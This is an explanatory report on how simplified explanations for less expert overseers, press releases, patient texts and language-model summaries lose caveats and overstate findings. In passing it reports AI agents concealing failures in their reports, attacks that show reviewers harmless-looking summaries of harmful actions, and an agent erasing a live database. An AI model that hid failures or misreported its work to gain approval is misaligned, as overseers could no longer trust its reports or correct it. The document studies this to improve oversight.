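# How simplifying explanations for less expert overseers can drop safety-relevant information

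## What does it mean to simplify an explanation for a less expert overseer?

An AI system that writes software or analyses data usually explains its work as well. The explanation matters most when the reader could not have done the work and cannot check it line by line. Simplifying an explanation means rewriting it so that such a reader can follow it, by changing words, cutting content or both. The rewrite can remove limits, doubts, risks and conditions that the reader's decision depends on, even when every sentence left in it is true.

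### Overseers and scalable oversight

An overseer is the person or model that judges an AI system's work and can approve, correct or stop it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor a system and intervene when they see a need to, and measures its success by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. To intervene, a person needs enough understanding to recognise that action is necessary and enough control to take it. Simplifying an explanation changes the overseer's understanding but not their control, so if it leaves out a danger, the overseer can still stop the system but won't know that they should.

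A weaker overseer has less skill or knowledge in the task than the system they are judging. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, point out that users also lack the time and attention to check long outputs, so circumstances can make even an expert a weak overseer. A senior engineer with a few minutes to approve dozens of changes will read the summary, much as a novice would.

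This situation is now common at companies that build AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75 per cent of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026), which also quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, including in safety evaluations, and that human staff may then struggle to understand the oversight itself. The weaker overseer who reads a plain report may therefore be a person or a less capable model.

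Scalable oversight research looks for ways to supervise AI systems whose work the overseer cannot fully check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The usual strategy, as AISI puts it, is to reduce a hard judgement to an easier one that people can make reliably, for instance by having two strong models debate in front of a judge. Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such a protocol in production.

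In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) proposed "sandwiching", in which researchers pick a task that a model does better than laypeople but worse than experts, then try to help the laypeople match the experts' judgement. Bowman and colleagues ran the first test, using answer keys in place of experts. People who chatted with an unreliable assistant scored about 10 percentage points higher than the assistant alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. One aid Cotra suggested was getting models to explain themselves "in simpler terms" that connect to what overseers already understand. Simplification was therefore introduced as a remedy for weak oversight, and it still is one. Although it can lose information, an overseer who refuses every simplified account may be left with one too technical to judge.

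### Three operations in one rewrite

Simplifying an explanation can mean replacing hard words, shortening it, or choosing what to mention, and a writer or a model often does all three in one pass.

Replacing words with simpler ones can leave the meaning intact. *Progressive Document-level Text Simplification via Large Language Models* (2025) treats word replacement as a separate stage, after changes to the structure of the text, and gives the example of "utilize" becoming "use". But some replacements shift the meaning. In *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026), an entry in a shared competition on simplifying scientific writing, the model receives a sample edit that turns "dyspareunia (difficult or painful sexual intercourse)" into "pain during sex". The new phrase is easier to read but no longer covers intercourse that is difficult without being painful.

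Shortening a text removes information once there is no repetition left to cut. Choosing what to mention also leaves information out, but it doesn't necessarily make the text shorter. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) places simplification strategies on a scale from omission to explanation, with unchanged text in the middle. A plain version with a lot of added explanation can be longer than its source and still lack an important warning.

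The competition entry shows how easily the operations merge. Its prompt instructs the model to replace medical jargon with everyday words, and also to delete confidence intervals, risk ratios and p-values while keeping percentages and the number of participants. A confidence interval gives a range of values that are plausible given the data. Deleting it deprives a reader who is deciding whether to rely on the result of a direct measure of how uncertain it is, though to an editor the interval may look like more jargon.

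Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025), in *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, give a formal way to separate harmless trimming from damaging loss. They treat a text as a set of facts, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Let S be the facts in the source, G the facts in the simplified text, and I the facts that are important given the purpose of the simplification. Then:

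- lost content is (S ∩ I) \ G: important facts from the source that the simplified text lacks;
- summarisation is (S \ I) \ G: unimportant facts that the simplified text lacks, which is no error;
- clarification is (G ∩ I) \ S: important facts that the simplified text adds, such as a definition, which is no error either.

Which facts belong in I depends on the audience. Vendeville and colleagues note that a technical detail that a language learner can do without may be crucial to a non-expert who wants to understand the document. For an overseer, a fact belongs in I if it is safety-relevant, meaning that it bears on possible harm and could change the decision to approve, correct or stop the work. The general definition that Vendeville and colleagues start from is narrower in one respect, since it counts a fact as important when it is essential to the central point or purpose of the source.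 A warning about an unlikely failure may contribute almost nothing to the central point, so a summariser that does its ordinary job well could drop it.

### What an overseer needs to know

Suppose an AI agent proposes a change to a database. Its full report describes the change and notes that an administrator must approve it before it runs. The report also notes that nobody has tested the rollback, the procedure for restoring the database to its earlier state if something goes wrong. The overseer, who is not a database engineer, instead receives a plain version that describes the change as one that "works and is ready".

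The example is invented, but agents have already made irreversible errors in live systems. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) lists database erasures by Replit's coding agent among them.

Safety-relevant information falls into four kinds.

| Kind | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope limit | Where does the claim hold? | A drug trial enrolled only adults, so its result does not cover children. |
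| Uncertainty | How well supported is the claim? | Nobody has tested the rollback. |
| Risk of harm | What could go wrong, and for whom? | A failed change could destroy customers' records. |
| Condition | What must happen before anyone acts? | An administrator must approve the change. |

The kinds overlap. The plain version omits that the rollback is untested, which hides both an uncertainty and a risk. The procedure might work, but any failure is more serious because nobody knows whether the damage could be undone.

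Unlike the rest, conditions still apply when the evidence improves. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues that in software projects, skill at foreseeing a decision's consequences does not give an agent the right to make that decision, even if the skill exceeds every human engineer's. Even if the agent were certain that the database change would succeed, it would still need the administrator's approval. Similarly, Casper and colleagues describe a Singaporean governance framework that asks organisations to set checkpoints for human approval, including before irreversible actions. In the database case, the untested rollback is a good reason to require approval, and the plain version omits both the requirement and the reason for it.

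### False statements, incomplete statements and why they arise

If the plain version had claimed that the rollback had passed its tests, it would have been false, and anyone with the test log could have shown that. But "the change works" may be true, and a fact-checker who compared it with the full report would find nothing to correct. "Ready" is true if it means that the agent has finished, and false if it means that the change can run now. Plain words are often ambiguous in this way, and an overseer in a hurry will probably choose the reading that lets the work proceed.

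A true but incomplete statement misleads because readers draw conclusions from what it leaves out. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) applies the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims to machine explanations. Under one of these, the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. An overseer who assumes that the speaker is following this maxim will expect to hear about any serious problem with the rollback. If the explanation omits one, the overseer will wrongly conclude that there is none, even though every sentence in it is true.

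The same thing can happen without words. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the viewers thought it was holding the ball and gave positive feedback. The video was accurate, but it didn't show enough for them to tell the difference. Lang and Forré separate two obstacles to good judgement: an evaluator may see only part of what the system did, or may see all of it and lack the competence to assess it. Simplification makes the material easier to assess by showing the overseer less of it, so it reduces the second obstacle but increases the first.

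Omission appears to be at least as common as falsehood in machine simplification. Vendeville and colleagues collected 2,659 annotations of sentences from scientific abstracts that language models had simplified for a 2024 competition. Annotators marked a loss of important content in 19.56 per cent of cases, a contradiction of the source in 13.54 per cent, and a contradiction of general knowledge in 0.86 per cent. In a further 11.51 per cent they found overgeneralisation, where a broader term replaced a narrower one and changed the sentence's claim. These figures are rough because annotators agreed only weakly about which of these errors were present. This is unsurprising, since what counts as a loss depends on what one thinks the reader needs.

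Omissions can also be accidental or strategic. An omission is accidental when the writer drops content for a reason unrelated to the overseer's decision, such as a word limit, an instruction to delete figures, or a poor guess about what a layperson would want to know. It is strategic when the content is left out because it would have made approval less likely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, include reports that conceal failures among the ways agents give misleading accounts of their own behaviour. An outsider may also cause a strategic omission. Casper and colleagues cite work by Google DeepMind researchers, who anticipate attacks in which a human reviewer receives a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

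An overseer who sees only the plain version cannot tell these cases apart, because "works and is ready" reads the same in each. The remedy depends on the cause. Clearer instructions may be enough to prevent an accidental omission, but if the agent is deliberately concealing something, the overseer needs a source of information other than the agent's own account.

### Where the evidence comes from

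Much of the evidence on lost caveats comes from medicine and science communication, where researchers can compare a simplified text with its source and count what is missing. *Automated Feedback Loops to Protect Text Simplification with Generative AI* (2025) cites a finding by Tariq and colleagues that about 21 per cent of ChatGPT's simplifications of a medical text omitted key facts. Studies like this show that language models, at least those of the time, omit important information when they simplify.

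There is less direct evidence about overseers. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 experienced developers who supervise coding agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The researchers found that developers had trouble reviewing the agents' code and took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. These overseers relied on substitutes for the full work, but the interviews did not measure how many warnings the substitutes left out or how many bad approvals followed.

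It is therefore an inference that an agent's plain report loses safety-relevant information the way a lay summary of a drug trial does. The inference is supported by the fact that the three operations are the same and the same kind of language model often performs them. An untested rollback, like a wide confidence interval, also looks like a technical detail to someone writing for a layperson. But the two settings differ. An overseer can often question the agent or open the full record, which a reader of a health leaflet seldom can, and an overseer's job is to look for reasons to refuse. These differences may make the problem less serious for agents, but an agent reporting on its own work may also gain from approval in a way that a model summarising a stranger's paper does not. The medical figures can show that the loss is real and what kinds of content tend to disappear, but measuring the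 rate for agents and their overseers requires studies of agents and overseers.

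## What happens to caveats and harms when research is rewritten for the press and the public?

Health research goes through several rewrites before most people hear of it. Researchers write a paper for other specialists. A press officer, usually with the researchers' help, turns the paper into a press release, and journalists turn the release into news. Charities, drug companies and regulators write further versions for patients. Most of these texts are public, so comparing them can show where a claim grew stronger or a warning was dropped.

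### From the paper to the newspaper

In *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (2014), Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues collected 462 press releases on health-related research that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011. They compared each release with the paper it described and with any national news coverage, 668 stories in all. They used the paper as the baseline, regardless of its quality. They counted a release or story as exaggerated if, compared with the paper, it gave more direct advice, made a stronger causal claim from a correlation, or went further in applying findings from animals, cells or simulations to people.

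For causal claims, the researchers graded the wording on a seven-step scale.

| Step | Strength of claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No statement | Wine and cancer do not appear together |
| 2 | No relation | Drinking wine has no link to cancer |
| 3 | Correlational | Drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates |
| 4 | Ambiguous | Drinking wine linked to cancer risk |
| 5 | Conditional causal | Drinking wine might increase cancer risk |
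| 6 | Can cause | Drinking wine can increase cancer risk |
| 7 | Unconditionally causal | Drinking wine increases cancer risk |

From the third step up, neighbouring claims differ by only a word or two. A press officer who changes "is associated with increased cancer rates" to "increases cancer risk" makes the sentence shorter and easier to read, but also moves the claim from the third step to the seventh. This is certainty inflation, a rewrite that sounds more certain than its source. Coders graded only the title and first two sentences of each release and story, where the main claim normally appears, so a caveat lower down didn't affect the score.

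Among press releases about correlational studies, 33 per cent made a stronger causal claim than the paper did. Of the releases analysed for advice, 40 per cent gave more direct advice than the paper. Among releases about non-human research, 36 per cent went further than the paper in applying the findings to people.

News stories tended to match the press releases. After a release with an exaggerated causal claim, 81 per cent of stories exaggerated too, compared with 18 per cent after other releases, an odds ratio of roughly 20. The corresponding rates were 58 and 17 per cent for advice, and 86 and 10 per cent for claims about people drawn from non-human research. At the rates for causal claims, about 75 of the 105 or so stories with an exaggerated claim followed a release that already contained one. Universities seldom issue a release without the scientists' approval, so in most of these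 cases the researchers had probably seen the stronger wording before journalists did.

These figures show an association, which is weaker evidence than an experiment would give, because Sumner and colleagues observed what press officers wrote but did not control it. Some papers may simply be easy to exaggerate. A press officer and a journalist who both read about a correlation between stress and wine might each conclude that one causes the other, and the story would then match the release even if the journalist had never read the release.

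That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because journalists do use releases. Bossema, Burger and colleagues (2019), in *Expert quotes and exaggeration in health news*, re-examined the same UK stories and found that 64 per cent copied a quotation from the release. But a journalist who copies a quotation may not have taken the strength of the main claim from the release. Settling this requires an experiment that randomly varies the wording of releases, which researchers have since tried.

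### What held up in later studies

Two follow-ups used nearly the same method. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 releases, again from 2011, from eight journals, including *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and *Nature*. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) examined 348 releases from 2014 and 2015 from the original 20 universities, and two people coded every set of texts.

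| Type of claim | Source and year of releases | Releases that exaggerated | Stories that exaggerated after such a release | Stories that exaggerated after other releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Universities, 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Causal | Journals, 2011 | 21% | 80% | 26% |
| Causal | Universities, 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Advice | Universities, 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Advice | Journals, 2011 | 23% | 46% | 25% |
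| Advice | Universities, 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Non-human to human | Universities, 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Non-human to human | Journals, 2011 | 11% | Too few to compare | Too few to compare |
| Non-human to human | Universities, 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

The link for causal claims is very stable across the three samples. The link for advice disappeared in the replication, and Bratton and colleagues suspect that the definition of exaggerated advice is at fault. If a study finds less disease among people who eat chocolate, a responsible press officer may add that readers shouldn't overindulge. The coding rules count this warning as exaggerated advice if it isn't in the paper, even though it makes the text safer. The 40 per cent figure for advice is therefore a poor measure of distortion.

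The causal scale also makes distinctions that readers may miss. Bratton and colleagues cite a study by Adams and others in which readers did not consistently distinguish the correlational, ambiguous and conditional steps, so changing "associated with" to "might increase" may not change what a reader understands. When those researchers merged the three steps and reanalysed the 2011 data, the rate of exaggeration fell but the link between releases and news remained.

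For non-human research, the rate among universities fell from 36 to 21 per cent. Researchers and press officers had told the team that they sometimes avoided mentioning animals to keep attention away from their laboratories. In 2014 most of these universities signed the Concordat on Openness on Animal Research, which committed them to include such information in media releases. Bratton and colleagues think the agreement probably explains the fall, although a comparison of two periods cannot prove it. If they are right, some of the earlier omissions were made mainly to avoid attention rather than to make the science easier to follow.

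Journals' press releases exaggerated less than universities' did in the same year. This fits poorly with a common belief among scientists that they restrain press officers, since researchers usually have less say in a journal's release than in their own university's. Sumner and colleagues suggest that journals may feel less need to compete for attention because they publish on regular dates and news desks already follow them.

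### Which caveats reach the reader

A press release can keep the paper's cautious verb but drop its limitations, or state the limitations under an overconfident headline. To study caveats separately, Sumner and colleagues pooled their university and journal releases and searched the full text of each. A typical caveat was a warning that a population study could not establish whether sugary drinks raise blood pressure. Of 428 releases about correlational research, 62 (14 per cent) included a caveat about the causal claim. Of 188 that gave explicit advice, 29 (15 per cent) qualified it. There were fewer than five caveats about applying non-human research to people, too few to analyse. Releases with caveats were no less likely to exaggerate than those without.

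The researchers searched releases and stories for caveats but did not count them in the papers, so these percentages don't show how many the press officers removed. When a release about correlational research contained a caveat, 46 per cent of the resulting stories also had one, compared with 10 per cent when it did not. Journalists evidently don't discard caveats routinely, but more than half of the stories based on a release with a caveat had none.

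Winters, Larsson and colleagues (2019), in *The association between quality measures of medical university press releases*, looked at a wider range of content in five countries. They examined the 170 medical university releases that had led to news coverage, and 496 news stories. All 170 releases reported the main results correctly, and 36 (21 per cent) mentioned the most important limitations. The figures for the stories were almost the same, at 98 per cent for main results and 21 per cent for limitations.

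Journalists also treated different kinds of content differently:

| Content | Stories that included it when the release did | Stories that included it when the release did not |
|---|---|---|
| Figures for the results | 82% | 6% |
| Control group | 53% | 9% |
| Important limitations | 48% | 11% |
| Source of funding | 9% | 5% |

Figures included in a release usually reached the public, and limitations did so about half the time. Funding, which tells readers who might have an interest in the result, almost never reached them, even though 59 per cent of releases disclosed it. Information left out of a release is rarely restored later, and the next writer may still drop what the release includes. The coding involved a fair amount of judgement, and coders agreed only moderately, so small differences between the rows mean little.

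Press officers may omit caveats for fear of losing coverage, but there is little evidence that caveats reduce coverage. In the pooled data, 63 per cent of releases with a caveat about a causal claim received news coverage, against 47 per cent of those without, although press officers may have added caveats mainly when they already expected interest. None of the three British studies found that exaggerated releases received clearly more coverage. But a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues discuss found that exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news, so the fear may be justified in some places.

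A second explanation is that writers may exaggerate by accident. Sumner and colleagues point out that many of the exaggerations are slight, and that writers may produce them when they try to use plainer, more direct language and fewer words per sentence. A careful writer following ordinary style advice could replace "is associated with an increase in" with "boosts" without noticing that "boosts" implies causation.

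### Spin that starts in the abstract

The British studies use the paper as their baseline, but papers also contain their own summaries. In *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012) studied 70 press releases about randomised trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. They looked for "spin", which they define as reporting that emphasises the benefit of the experimental treatment, whether intentionally or not. Examples include highlighting a favourable subgroup when the main result showed no significant difference, and presenting a failure to find a difference as proof that two treatments are equivalent.

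Spin appeared in the conclusions of 28 of the 70 abstracts (40 per cent) and in 33 of the releases (47 per cent). It appeared in 93 per cent of releases whose abstracts contained spin, but in only 17 per cent of the rest. In an analysis that also allowed for trial size and journal type, spin in the abstract was the only factor that predicted spin in the release. Much of the distortion thus began in the specialists' own abstracts, before anyone had simplified the work for outsiders.

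Only 24 of the 70 releases (34 per cent) mentioned the safety of the treatment, 14 gave figures for it, and 10 reported the limitations of the trial.

The part of the study most useful for oversight tested whether these changes alter a decision. Pairs of assessors read the full paper, the release or the news story, and judged whether patients should get the treatment. Those who read releases did not see the paper.

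| Verdict on the treatment | From the full paper | From the press release |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 38 (54%) | 55 (79%) |
| Neutral | 18 (26%) | 2 (3%) |
| Not beneficial | 14 (20%) | 13 (18%) |

Nearly all of the change came from the middle row. Assessors who read the paper often concluded that the evidence did not settle the matter, but those who read the release almost never did. Assessors rated the treatment more favourably from the release than from the paper in 19 cases, and less favourably in 3. Overestimates occurred for 46 per cent of the smaller trials, where caution mattered most, and 9 per cent of the larger ones. They were also more common when the release contained spin (48 per cent, against 8 per cent when it did not). The exact figures are uncertain because they come from 70 trials over four months and the verdicts depend on judgement, but the shift towards favourable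 verdicts is large.

Qureshi, Mayo-Wilson and Li (2021), in *Summaries of harms in systematic reviews are unreliable Paper 1*, warn that published reports of clinical trials contain limited information about harms. A press release could therefore include every harm reported in the paper and still give readers too favourable a picture, and comparing the release with the paper would not reveal the problem.

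### Texts written for patients

Press releases are written to attract attention, so some of their omissions may be meant to promote the research. Summaries for patients have a different purpose, and some of their publishers are strongly committed to presenting balanced evidence.

Cochrane, an international non-profit network, publishes systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a medical question. Each review has a plain-language summary, and in 2013 Cochrane issued standards for these summaries. In *Cochrane plain language summaries are highly heterogeneous with low adherence to the standards*, Jelicic Kadic, Fidahic and colleagues (2016) checked 1,738 summaries and found that none fully met the standards. Among the 1,562 whose reviews had found at least one study, 91 per cent gave the number of studies, but only 56 per cent addressed the quality of the studies and 15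 per cent described the participants. An overseer needs these last two details because study quality affects how certain the findings are, and the choice of participants limits whom they apply to.

Only 11 summaries (0.7 per cent) mentioned GRADE, the system Cochrane uses to rate the quality of evidence, although the standards required it. The 56 per cent figure is a better guide to the loss, which the GRADE figure overstates because a writer can tell readers that the evidence is weak without naming a rating system.

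Cochrane's writers were much better at following instructions to leave material out than instructions to include it. Almost all summaries omitted details of the literature search (99 per cent) and unexplained statistics (98 per cent), as instructed. Three-quarters were shorter than the recommended 400 words, and one had only 46. More than half still contained technical terms that the standards told writers to avoid.

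Harms were often missing as well. *Self-care for anxiety and depression* covers 22 Cochrane summaries on treatments that people can use by themselves. Ten did not mention possible harms, although two of those came from reviews that had found no studies. Six discussed specific harms, and the other six told readers that information on harms was missing or limited. Those last six show that a lay summary can report a lack of evidence in one sentence. When a summary doesn't mention harms, readers can easily mistake the omission for evidence of safety. Here too the omissions did little for readability, since half of the 22 summaries were written at a level suited to university graduates.

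Medicine leaflets show the opposite pattern, listing harms but omitting evidence of benefit. *Communication of anticancer drug benefits and related uncertainties to patients and clinicians* (Davis, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) examined 29 cancer drugs that the European Medicines Agency first approved between 2017 and 2019. For each drug, it compared the agency's scientific assessment with the official text for clinicians, the patient leaflet and a summary for the public. European law requires leaflets to list side effects but only permits them to describe benefits. No leaflet described how researchers had studied the drug or what benefit patients could expect. Seventy-two per cent of the clinicians' texts reported whether there was evidence that the drug prolonged life, compared with 13 per cent of the public summaries.

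The EMA's assessors had raised concerns about the reliability of the evidence for almost all of these drugs, but those concerns rarely appeared in the shorter texts, even the ones for clinicians. Simplifying for laypeople cannot explain this omission, because doctors could have understood the concerns. The study design was in nearly all the texts for clinicians but in none of the patient leaflets, as one would expect if the writers judged it too technical for patients.

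### What changes between the professional and the patient version

Researchers can study the rewriting itself in two collections of paired texts from 2026. For *PlainPairs*, Kraishan (2026) assembled 35,177 US prescription labels that each contain a section for prescribers and a text for patients. Many of the patient texts are Medication Guides, which US rules require for drugs that pose a serious public health concern.

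The guides are certainly simpler. On the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates a US school grade from the length of words and sentences, the median guide is at grade 8.7 and the median section on warnings and precautions is at grade 16.1. Kraishan also counted features of the wording:

| Feature | Prescriber sections | Medication Guides |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that address the reader as "you" | 0.2 per 100 | 41.2 per 100 |
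| Sentences that give a command | 8.2 per 100 | 24.7 per 100 |
| Sentences on whom to contact | 1.1 per 100 | 16.3 per 100 |
| Percentages | 10.8 per 1,000 words | 0.17 per 1,000 words |

Only 3.3 per cent of guides contain any percentage, while 91.5 per cent of the prescriber sections on adverse reactions do. Patients learn that a side effect can happen and whom to call if it does, but seldom how often it happens. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System* gives the example of the guide for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic, which lists nausea, constipation, anxiety and other side effects together, so patients cannot tell which affect most users and which affect fewer than one in a hundred.

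Counting percentages is a limited measure of lost information, because words such as "common" and "rare" also convey frequency. Kraishan withheld the counts of these vaguer words because a hand check had found too many errors. The collection also matches whole sections by topic, so it cannot show whether a particular warning was carried over. Still, the pattern suggests that the rewritten texts name the risks and add instructions but drop the information a reader needs to weigh one risk against another. An overseer who received such a text would know what to worry about but would have trouble deciding whether a risk was serious enough to justify refusing.

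The same collection includes cancer summaries from the US National Cancer Institute, in versions for professionals and for patients. The median patient version has 47 per cent as many words as its professional counterpart. A text that much shorter cannot keep everything, so its writers have to judge what matters.

Brocai, Papagno and Ohta (2026), in *PlainMedScale*, argue that this view depends on what the text is for. They aligned German and English articles at four levels of difficulty and, after reading a sample, assigned each level a main function: reference for professionals, explanation for interested laypeople, support for patients' decisions, and basic access for people who need the simplest wording. On this account, an omission is a fault only if it stops the text from serving its function.

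Four English passages on the causes of appendicitis differ in how much uncertainty and danger they convey. The MSD Manuals' version for professionals says the disease "is thought to result from" a blockage and warns of gangrene and perforation. The MSD version for consumers makes the uncertainty more obvious, opening by saying that the cause "is not fully understood", and keeps the warning that an untreated appendix can rupture. The German health ministry's site describes how a blockage leads to inflammation and possibly a hole, without indicating that the explanation is uncertain. The passage from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) gives "something getting stuck" as a frequent cause and does not mention rupture.

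The MSD consumer version shows that plain language and caution need not conflict, since its hedge is both simpler and stronger than the original. The other differences are harder to interpret because the four passages come from three publishers and are not successive rewrites of one text. Each passage also covers only causes, so the NHS article may well warn about rupture elsewhere.

### How far AI explanations resemble these texts

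An AI agent that reports to a less expert overseer is in some ways like a university announcing a discovery. In both cases, a writer describes expert work to a reader who knows less, and decides what that reader will see. Whether the findings about human writers also apply to AI agents depends largely on why the human writers leave things out.

In *Communicating Science*, an editorial in *Environmental Health Perspectives*, Schroeder (2010) acknowledges that a press release does no good unless it attracts the media, and that this gives its writers an incentive to sacrifice balance. Winters and colleagues describe university releases as part of a branding strategy. An agent reporting on a database change has no brand to promote, so if publicity were the main cause of lost caveats, the press studies would have little bearing on agents.

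The patient texts suggest that publicity is not the main reason caveats and harms are left out, or at least not the only one. Drug companies draft the patient leaflets and might prefer to keep doubts out of them, but the EMA's own medical writers draft the public summaries, which also rarely conveyed the assessors' concerns. Cochrane's purpose is to give people reliable evidence, yet 44 per cent of its summaries did not address the quality of the studies. Limited space and a guess about what laypeople can use seem to be enough to cause these omissions, and both apply to an agent's plain report.

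Motive probably still affects how much information is left out. Journals exaggerated less than universities, and universities became more open about animal research after promising to be. It would therefore be a mistake to expect agents to match a figure such as 33 per cent. An agent's rate could be lower because it doesn't need headlines, or higher if its training has rewarded it for winning approval.

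The second large difference is that every one of these press releases describes a published paper, which other specialists reviewed before publication. Readers can check the release against the paper, but this check is limited in practice. Yavchitz and colleagues found that only half of the releases included a link or full reference to the paper. Cochrane's summaries do link to the full reviews, but according to *Who can you trust?*, free access depends on a national subscription or on the review being more than a year old. Laypeople who reach the paper may also not understand it.

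Researchers could identify exaggeration in press releases because they had the more careful original papers to compare them with. An overseer can often open the agent's full record, but usually no outside reviewer has examined it, and no wider readership will notice a discrepancy later. Sometimes the agent may have written only the plain explanation, leaving no full one to compare it with.

In a combined set of British and Dutch news stories, Bossema and colleagues found that those with a fresh quotation obtained by the journalist, most often from one of the study's own authors, exaggerated causal claims about as often as those without one (28 against 26 per cent). Stories that quoted an independent expert exaggerated less often, at 13 per cent compared with 28 per cent for the rest. Only 46 stories quoted an independent expert, however, and the journalists who sought one may have been more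 careful to begin with. If the pattern carries over to overseers, one who doubts a plain report would gain more from consulting someone who had no part in the work than from questioning the agent again.

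## Do language models overstate findings when they summarise or rewrite them?

Language models now do much of the rewriting that press officers and medical writers do. They can overgeneralise a finding, applying it to more people, times or actions than the source does, or they can make it sound more certain. These errors can occur separately. For example, "this drug may help children" is tentative, but it is still too broad if the trial enrolled only adults.

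### Conclusions that become broader

For *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most were summaries of abstracts from leading journals such as *The Lancet* and *Nature*, and 600 were summaries of full articles on clinical studies. Two specialists classified the conclusions of each original and each summary, looking for three kinds of shift between them.

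| Shift | Original | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| From a limited claim to a generic one | Among patients who had a hip or knee replaced for osteoarthritis, aspirin led to more blood clots within 90 days than enoxaparin did | Enoxaparin is more effective than aspirin at preventing clots after these operations |
| From past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
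| From description to recommendation | The results support using the Mediterranean diet for patients who already have heart disease | These patients should consider it as a preferred diet |

A generic statement, such as "statins reduce heart attacks", makes a claim about a whole category without giving a quantity. Readers can take it to mean all patients, most of them or only some.

In one example from the study, a trial of the diabetes drug dulaglutide concluded that a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. The drug had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, summarised this by calling dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with the disease. The original conclusion did not say the drug was safe. The summary also omits the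 dose, the 26-week duration and the comparison with a placebo, so a doctor can't tell from it whether the drug beat an existing treatment or whether anyone followed the patients for longer than six months.

Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained a broad conclusion, which left 80 that a model could broaden. The table gives the results for the six newer models when the researchers asked only for a summary.

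| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion (of 100) | Narrow abstracts that the model broadened (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | 22 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 29 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 48 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 71 |

LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened almost every abstract it could, and its count of broad conclusions rose to 73 when the researchers told it not to introduce inaccuracies. Anthropic's Claude models stayed closest to the source. The oldest of them, Claude 2, produced 19 broad conclusions, one fewer than the abstracts themselves contained. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced twice as many as the abstracts, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The difference for ChatGPT-4.5 was significant, but it produced only one more broad conclusion than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the two models performed about the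 same.

Newer models have since replaced all ten, so these rates are not estimates for current models. Peters and Chin-Yee concluded that newer models tended to do worse, and the rates rose from Claude 2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.3. But they fell from ChatGPT-4o to ChatGPT-4.5, so it is hard to predict whether the trend will continue.

Peters and Chin-Yee found that some shifts were more common than others in four older models, each of which summarised 200 abstracts. When simply asked for a summary, the models turned a limited claim into a generic one in 6.5 to 26.5 per cent of cases, depending on the model, but turned a description into a recommendation in only 1.5 to 3 per cent. All four removed recommendations more often than they added them. This is mildly reassuring for oversight, since an unwarranted recommendation is the most direct push towards approval. The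 models mostly lost information about whom and what the finding applied to.

### Comparison with human summaries

For the 100 clinical articles, the researchers also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which medical experts write for other experts. The expert summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the expert summaries. If 30 per cent of the expert summaries had contained one, for example, about 68 per cent of the models' summaries would have, which is just over twice the share rather than five times.

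The paper's own abstract describes this result as "nearly five times more likely", and news coverage broadened the claim further. Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify, in an analysis of 4,900 summaries. The comparison with experts covered 600 model summaries and did not include Llama.

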